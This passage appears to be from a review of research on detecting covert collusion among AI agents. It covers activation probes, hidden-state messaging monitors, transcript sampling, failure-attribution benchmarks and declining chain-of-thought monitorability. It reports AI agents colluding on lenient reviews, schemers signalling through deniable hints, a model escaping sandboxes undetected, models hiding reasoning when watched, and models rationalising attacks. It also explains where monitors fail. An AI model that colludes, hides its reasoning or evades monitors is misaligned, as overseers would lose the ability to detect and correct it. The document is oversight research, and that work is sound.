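| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that joined and agents that refused, same prompt | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The probe detects a trace of the decision, but it is not yet a good monitor. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 19% of attempts, or 45% when its training data included more kinds of innocent agents. If one rollout in a hundred were collusive, about 31% of the alarms from the 45% version would be real. Training on more agents that had joined didn't help. The most frequent false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly in private, which an operator doesn't want to disturb.

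Agents can also collude without any instruction if training has given them the goal. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the instruction to collude removed, and another on honest coordinators' replies. All agents then received the same honest prompt. In a pilot, agents running the first copy voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, and agents running the second never did.

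The probe trained on instructed colluders separated the two kinds of copy with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe reached 0.928. Both worked even on messages written before any of the fine-tuned agents had argued for the option in public. But neither had a usable threshold. The first probe flagged every committee with implanted agents, but also 21% of those with honestly trained copies. The decision probe raised no false alarms, but it caught only 14% of the committees with implanted agents.

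This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect a shared aim that no prompt mentions. But it comes from only ten scenarios, and the probe may have responded to the style of the training replies. The fine-tuned agents had also learned from colluders who had been told what to do, so they might not resemble a group that drifts into lenient reviewing by itself.

Mohsin and Rahman think the probes mostly detect an active goal to collude that the agent has not refused. In one experiment, they erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations while the agents wrote. The collusion success rate fell from 41% to 26%, and erasing a random direction had no such effect. Adding the direction to refusers did not make them collude. The model therefore seems to use this direction when it colludes, but the direction alone is not enough to cause collusion.

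A probe that detects instructions can still be useful, because an attacker may have put the instruction in a web page or file that the monitor never sees. But an operator who can read all the prompts could look for the instruction there.

### How far the newest version of NARCBench answers the criticism

The latest version of Rose and colleagues' paper doesn't cite Mohsin and Rahman, but it deals with some of the same concerns. The researchers acknowledge that probes could be responding to features of the prompt. They varied the scenarios and wording, and gave all agents in a committee the same final question. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should have.

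Even with these precautions, the colluders' instruction stays in their context, where it can affect every later activation. The random split can't reveal this effect, because no honest agent in it has the instruction.

The paper's data could have provided a first test. Agents did not always follow the instruction, and Rose and colleagues dropped 14 of the 50 collusive committee runs because the colluders did not both vote as planned or showed no sign of coordinating. If the probes respond to decisions, agents that ignored the instruction should have scored lower than those that followed it.

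It is unclear whether the new version avoids outcome leakage. One appendix describes recording the committees' activations during the three rounds of discussion, which would avoid it, but another still describes recording them at the final vote. The experiments with uninstructed collusion address the problem of instructions most directly, and their weak results fit Mohsin and Rahman's explanation.

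### Agents that communicate through hidden states

Some agents communicate by sending activations instead of text. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes a system in which a small trained network adjusts the scale of the sender's hidden states (its last-layer activations), which then go directly into the receiver's input. The receiver processes them as if they were text. Designers like this method because it is faster, but it leaves no readable message in the transcript.

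*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* reports that in one system of four agents, simple classifiers could identify the task and the sender's role almost perfectly from these hidden states.

It is less certain that receivers use this information. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* tested a well-known system of this kind and found that removing the transfer between agents did not hurt performance on mathematics and science questions. On programming tasks, agents using the transfer did better than a single agent, but agents exchanging ordinary text did better still. *LatentLens* (2026) likewise warns that a hidden state can contain relevant information in a form the receiver can't use. An investigator who decodes a suspicious message from one agent's hidden states has therefore shown signalling, but still has to show that another agent used the message.

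Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, propose a monitor that checks for both. Their framework, Verifiable Latent Alignments, saves each hidden-state message together with the public action that followed it. The monitor then applies three checks in order:

1. *Is the message unusual?* The monitor compares every number in it with the average for innocent messages in the same context.
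2. *Did it change what the receiver did?* The monitor compares the receiver's probabilities for each possible action with and without the message.
3. *Which features are responsible?* A sparse autoencoder trained on innocent messages shows whether rare or new features are active.

Their test case is an auction in which colluders try to keep bids low. Let $p$ be the receiver's probabilities for each bid $a$ after the message and $q$ its probabilities when the monitor blocks the message. The second check computes

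$$S_2=\max\big(0,\ \mathbb E_q[a]-\mathbb E_p[a]\big)+5\,D(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $D$ is the relative entropy. Suppose the receiver can bid 100 or 60 dollars. Without the message it bids 100 with probability 0.8, and with the message it does so with probability 0.3. The average bid falls from 92 to 72, the relative entropy is 0.58, and the score is $20+2.9=22.9$. The balance between the two parts depends on the unit of money, since recording the bids in cents would make the first part 2,000 and leave the second unchanged.

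When sender and receiver ran on the same model, the combined monitor had a mean AUROC of 0.993 across four small models, while none of the three checks averaged more than 0.82 alone. For pairs of different models, the combined monitor's mean AUROC was 0.854. In those cases, the monitor first has to learn from innocent messages how one model's hidden states correspond to the other's.

The monitor had an easy target because the agents used one fixed code, which the researchers had optimised in advance to make low bids likely, rather than inventing their own. The researchers also told the receiver in its prompt that a private signal would follow and asked it to work out the strategic intent. The code raised the share of low bids by 56 to 63 percentage points in three of the models and by 17 in the fourth. The positives used to calculate the AUROC also include cases of collusion in ordinary text,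 so it doesn't show how well the monitor detects hidden-state collusion alone.

Kaur and colleagues also replaced suspicious messages with innocent ones. This restored normal bidding completely, but only because the procedure replays what the agents would have done in an innocent run. They present the result as a check that the software works.

The second check is still a good idea for systems of this kind, because it is the hidden-state version of replacing a message and watching the receiver. It would respond to a message that changes the receiver's behaviour even if nobody could translate the message. However, the strict version of the monitor would use it only on messages that had already passed the first check, and a code that looks like ordinary traffic might not pass.

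### The access each method needs

| Method | What the monitor must be able to see or do | Examples it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe with a group test | Record every agent's activations | Colluding and innocent agents |
| AcMAS | Record final-layer activations | Innocent runs for each model |
| Unusual hidden-state messages | Record what agents pass to one another | Innocent messages in similar contexts |
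| Effect of a hidden-state message | Also see the receiver's probabilities and compare a run without the message | A matched run for each suspicious message |

Berg and colleagues' method, which finds groups from the dependence between agents' internal states, also requires access to every agent. Rose and colleagues list the settings where such access is realistic. A company that hosts all of its own agents can have it, as can anyone who runs open models. Developers and outside evaluators may have it before a model's release. A provider can run probes on its own models even if customers can't.

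Investigators can compute activations afterwards by running the same model over the transcript, so they don't have to save them at the time. They need the exact text that each agent had in its context, because missing prompts or deleted history would change the result. METR could not have done this for most of the agents on the July 2026 message board, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model they ran on.

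## What human and automated reviewers miss

Many operators and outside investigators have no access to activations, so their reviews depend on people or language models reading transcripts. Reviewers can only find a pattern in the transcripts they open. If a pattern appears in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts and a reviewer reads 300 at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-0.999^{300}\approx26\%.$$

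A reviewer would need to read about 3,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing a pattern that appears in 1 in 1,000. Reading 300 and finding nothing rules out, with 95% confidence, only patterns that appear in more than about 1% of transcripts.

One approval without tests looks like carelessness, so a reviewer may need a second example before suspecting a habit. The chance of at least two in those 300 transcripts is about 4%. Reviewers also overlook examples in transcripts they read. If they recognise the pattern only half the time, the 26% chance of finding at least one example falls to 14%.

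### Reading one agent at a time

Random sampling is even less effective when the evidence is split across two agents' transcripts. Suppose 1,000 transcripts come from 100 teams of ten, and two agents in one team are approving each other's bad changes. A reviewer who reads 300 transcripts chosen at random has a 9% chance of getting both agents' transcripts, while reading every transcript from 30 randomly chosen teams raises that chance to 30% for the same amount of reading.

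Having both transcripts doesn't help much if the reviewer judges them separately. The damage may even appear only in the transcript of a third agent, which spends hours fixing bugs it can't trace.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that a group of agents may lack a safety property that every member has. Its example is GTG-1002, an incident in which Anthropic's monitoring failed after someone deliberately split harmful tasks across a system of agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to unwanted results for the group. In such cases, a reviewer could read every agent's transcript correctly and still miss the problem.

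Transcripts from the largest teams are hard to read together. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 Claude agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic appointed one lead and 999 helpers but otherwise left them to organise themselves, and they claimed tasks and shared notes in a common database. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor later reviewed each of the team's actions. Such checks can catch a dangerous command but may miss coordination spread over many harmless ones. Looking for it by comparing the agents' transcripts two at a time would mean checking 499,500 pairs.

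### How well people agree

Two people who read the same transcript may label it differently, and the share of labels on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose two readers each mark a random 10% of transcripts as suspicious. They will agree on 82% of transcripts, mostly because neither marked them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

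$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

The two random readers score zero. To score 0.88, they would have to agree on about 98% of the transcripts.

Cemri and colleagues reported high agreement among experts (a kappa of 0.88) for MAST, their 2025 catalogue of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. But the experts had refined the definitions together over several rounds, and many of the failures, such as ignoring another agent's input, are fairly easy to see in a transcript. Readers would probably agree less often about whether a phrase like "small tidy-up" is a code or a habit.

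### Finding the responsible agent and step

Several benchmarks test whether a language model can work out why a group of agents failed. The model has to name the step where the decisive error occurred and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

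Automated reviewers did poorly at locating errors in transcripts in 2025. On Who&When, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step that caused it. On TRAIL, a set of 148 transcripts in which people had marked the errors, the best model scored 11% at locating and classifying those errors.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, did much better with a method that connects related steps before judging them:

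1. Link each request to its result, and each assignment to the work that carried it out.
2. Link each step to the earlier information it uses.
3. Mark steps that may violate the task's requirements.
4. Trace where each suspicious step got its information and what later steps did with its output.
5. Have a language model choose the decisive error from this map.

In one example, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12, a second agent overlooked one of the films at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method traced the error to step 16 by following the links.

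The table compares DeFA with simpler ways of using the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within three steps | Who&When Pro: agent | Who&When Pro: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything in one pass | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Judge one step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

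DeFA's advantage on Who&When is mostly in how precisely it locates the error. Reading the whole transcript in one pass gets within three steps of the error almost as often, which may be good enough if a person then reads the surrounding steps.

Who&When Pro looks far easier than Who&When, even for the simplest method. Who&When has 184 failed runs by agents built on GPT-4o, according to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026). Researchers built Who&When Pro by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping only those that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). This makes the correct answer certain, but an inserted error may stand out more than one that developed naturally. The two benchmarks also use different agents and tasks, so insertion may not explain the whole difference in difficulty.

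Even the lower scores probably overstate how well the same models would do at finding covert coordination. In these benchmarks, the model is told that the run failed and that one step was decisive. A colluding team may appear to succeed, and its transcript may contain no decisive step, since correcting one lenient review would leave the others in place.

### Partners who find each other in public

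In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier stage of collusion, when an agent is looking for a willing partner. Three, five or seven agents discussed a software project in a channel that all of them and a monitor could read. Two were schemers that wanted to identify each other, but neither knew how many of the other agents, if any, shared its role. The remaining agents had instructions to do their work and flag anything suspicious.

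A run lasted up to 15 rounds. Each schemer had one chance to name a partner privately, and the pair succeeded if they named each other. In some runs, the researchers advised the schemers to communicate through deniable hints, while in others they gave no advice on how to find a partner. Each percentage in the table comes from 30 runs.

| Agents in the channel | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no advice | Gemini 2.5 Pro, advised | Claude Sonnet 4.6, advised | GPT-5.1, advised | Random guessing |
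|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 93% | 90% | 43% | 25% |
| 5 | 43% | 57% | 83% | 13% | 6% |
| 7 | 37% | 60% | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Claude and GPT never succeeded without advice. Claude often avoided signalling because it might be caught, while GPT mostly waited for the other schemer to reveal itself. The ordinary agents never flagged anyone.

The researchers then gave the public messages to three kinds of monitor. One scored each message separately, one kept notes as the conversation went on, and one read the whole conversation afterwards. Each kind ran on models from all three developers. For the Gemini pairs that received no advice, the monitors' AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.70. With thresholds that flagged 5% of ordinary agents, the monitors caught at least one schemer in 17% to 45% of successful pairs.

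Monitors that read the whole conversation still missed most of these pairs, which had been left to find their own method. A Gemini monitor caught 22% of them, and a Claude monitor caught 38%. The same monitors had caught 82% and 78% of the successful Gemini pairs that received the researchers' advice.

Some detections are luck. A monitor that flagged 5% of agents at random would catch at least one of two schemers about 10% of the time, so 22% is a small improvement. The false-alarm rate applies to each agent, so the rate for a whole team is higher. In an innocent team of seven, the chance of flagging somebody would be about 30% if the errors were independent. If one team in 100 contained schemers and the monitor caught 38% of them, only about one flagged team in 80 would be a real case.

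A second experiment suggests that monitors sometimes understand a hint but choose not to act on it. Two agents could gain by both taking points from a third, and an observer could fine the one who proposed it. When the proposal was vague, the observers recognised an attempt to collude in 81% to 99% of their written reasoning, yet they imposed smaller fines than for an open proposal. Those that held back said the message could be innocent. The intended partners treated the vague message as an invitation in 74% to 83% of cases.

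Reluctance can't fully explain the missed pairs in the software channel, though. Each monitor there gave a suspicion score, and the low AUROC means that no threshold would have separated the schemers well from ordinary agents.

The schemers were instructed to find a partner, so the study doesn't show how often agents would look for one without being told to. It also counts the agents as successful once they recognize each other, even if they don't go on to collude. A monitor that missed this stage might still catch what the pair did next.

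### Length and missing context

In a long transcript, many steps can separate a mistake from its visible result. Deng and colleagues' method divides such transcripts into segments and gives the model one segment in full, with summaries of the rest. Their tests indicate that this helps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that another method, which tracks how errors spread, kept relatively strong step accuracy on longer transcripts.

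More context doesn't always improve a review. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, monitors that kept notes were better than monitors that judged each message separately at catching Gemini pairs that had received advice, but not at catching pairs that hadn't.

Reviewers also make errors because they lack information. Kaushik and colleagues' monitors could not read the schemers' private notes, and in many of Mohsin and Rahman's committees, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote.

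Someone who reviews failures may not know the right answer to the task. *BLADE* (2026) describes tests that withhold it, since a reviewer who has the answer can work backwards from the mistake. The researchers also removed information left over from the benchmark's construction that revealed where errors had been inserted, because seeing it would inflate a model's score.

### Reasoning that reviewers can no longer read

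METR relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning in July 2026, but such reasoning is becoming less complete as evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors rely on are weakening, based on AISI's tests of models before release. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

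According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. A model with this ability could work out how to respond to a partner's signal without leaving the calculation in the transcript.

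Newer models were also better at leaving specified topics out of their reasoning when researchers told them to. They still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words, so long reasoning can help a reviewer. Because these tests used explicit instructions, they don't show how often models omit things in ordinary work.

AISI also tested a monitor that reads only an agent's actions. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

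The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI describing a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports OpenAI research into the causes. Base models that predict text better and models with some newer designs can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expect the problem to grow as models improve.

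Agents may also behave differently because they expect a reviewer. In 96% of the runs of one evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in a test, according to 凤凰网科技. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored. Detection rates from tests may therefore be poor estimates of rates in ordinary work.

### Reviewers that accept the agents' account

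A reviewer can have all the evidence and still accept an agent's excuse for its behaviour, as METR saw when its analysis agents played down a deceptive code change.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found excuses of this kind when they recreated an AISI security incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers think such justifications could make monitoring harder, but they did not measure how often they mislead a monitor.

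METR's analysis agents also ran on a model that had taken part in the attack, and models may be more lenient toward their own kind. Kaushik and colleagues' results don't show whether they are. The Gemini monitor caught 22% of the Gemini pairs without advice, while the Claude monitor caught 38%. But only 45 such pairs succeeded, so this difference could easily be chance, and the Gemini monitor did slightly better on pairs with advice. Even if it isn't lenient, a related model may overlook the agents' odd habits because it shares them.

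### Which remedies help

Joint reading has some of the best evidence behind it. By linking related steps across agents, Deng and colleagues located the exact error on Who&When 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points more often than the best competing method. Accuracy fell when they removed the links that traced each error's effects but kept the same candidate steps. These were ordinary failures, so the gain in detecting collusion could be larger or smaller.

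Telling a monitor what to look for also helps. Kaushik and colleagues wrote descriptions of the schemers' strategies from two thirds of the runs, then tested monitors given these descriptions on the remaining third. For Gemini pairs without advice, detection at a 5% false-alarm rate rose from 17–45% to 27–54%. Monitors that kept notes improved most consistently. Someone investigating an unknown convention has no such description at first, but could write one after finding a few cases and then search again.

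Investigators can estimate how much a reviewer misses by testing it on known cases. AISI tested a cheating monitor on examples that people had identified by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as minimum estimates because the monitor still misses some cases. Investigators can also plant cases. Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted episodes of collusion and 9 real ones. If the reviewer is equally good at finding both kinds, there are about $9/0.6=15$ real episodes. With only 20 planted cases, the reviewer's true recall could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real episodes between about 11 and 25.

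Planted cases can be too easy, however. Reading each run in one pass found the exact error in about 70% of the runs with inserted errors on Who&When Pro, but in only 18% of the runs on Who&When. If planted collusion is similarly obvious, the estimate of what the reviewer missed will be far too low. Investigators can reduce this risk by copying the wording and timing of real cases, but only for kinds of collusion already found.

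Comparing the findings of two reviewers who work separately gives an estimate of how many cases both missed, without planted cases. Suppose one finds 12 episodes, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's cases, so its 10 are probably about half of all cases, which implies a total of about 20. Together they found 16, so both missed about 4. This works only if their errors are independent. Two copies of one model tend to miss the same things, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes any code that neither reviewer can recognise.

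Investigators who still have the model can question it. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors did better when researchers asked a model follow-up questions and gave the monitors the reasoning behind the model's answers. The direct questions to Mythos 5 also helped, because its answers contradicted its earlier justification.

Developers may also be able to make future transcripts easier to read. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe extra training that rewards a model for increasing the mutual information between its written reasoning and its output. This training made three models with degraded reasoning easier to monitor, including one whose reasoning had become compressed. It doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't directly reward the model for fooling one.

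These remedies cannot recover activity missing from the transcripts or correct records that agents have falsified. Reviewers can detect both problems by checking an outside log. METR found out how incomplete its first transcripts were by comparing them with the message board. AISI learned from a security alert that a model had run code on an outside service while trying to cheat on an impossible test.

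Anthropic's setup for the Fermat proof would make it fairly easy to log who wrote each note and who read it. Martin explains that each agent's sandbox connected to the outside only through a gateway, which passed its requests to the shared database and code repository. A log at the gateway could record this activity even if an agent later lost or altered its own records.
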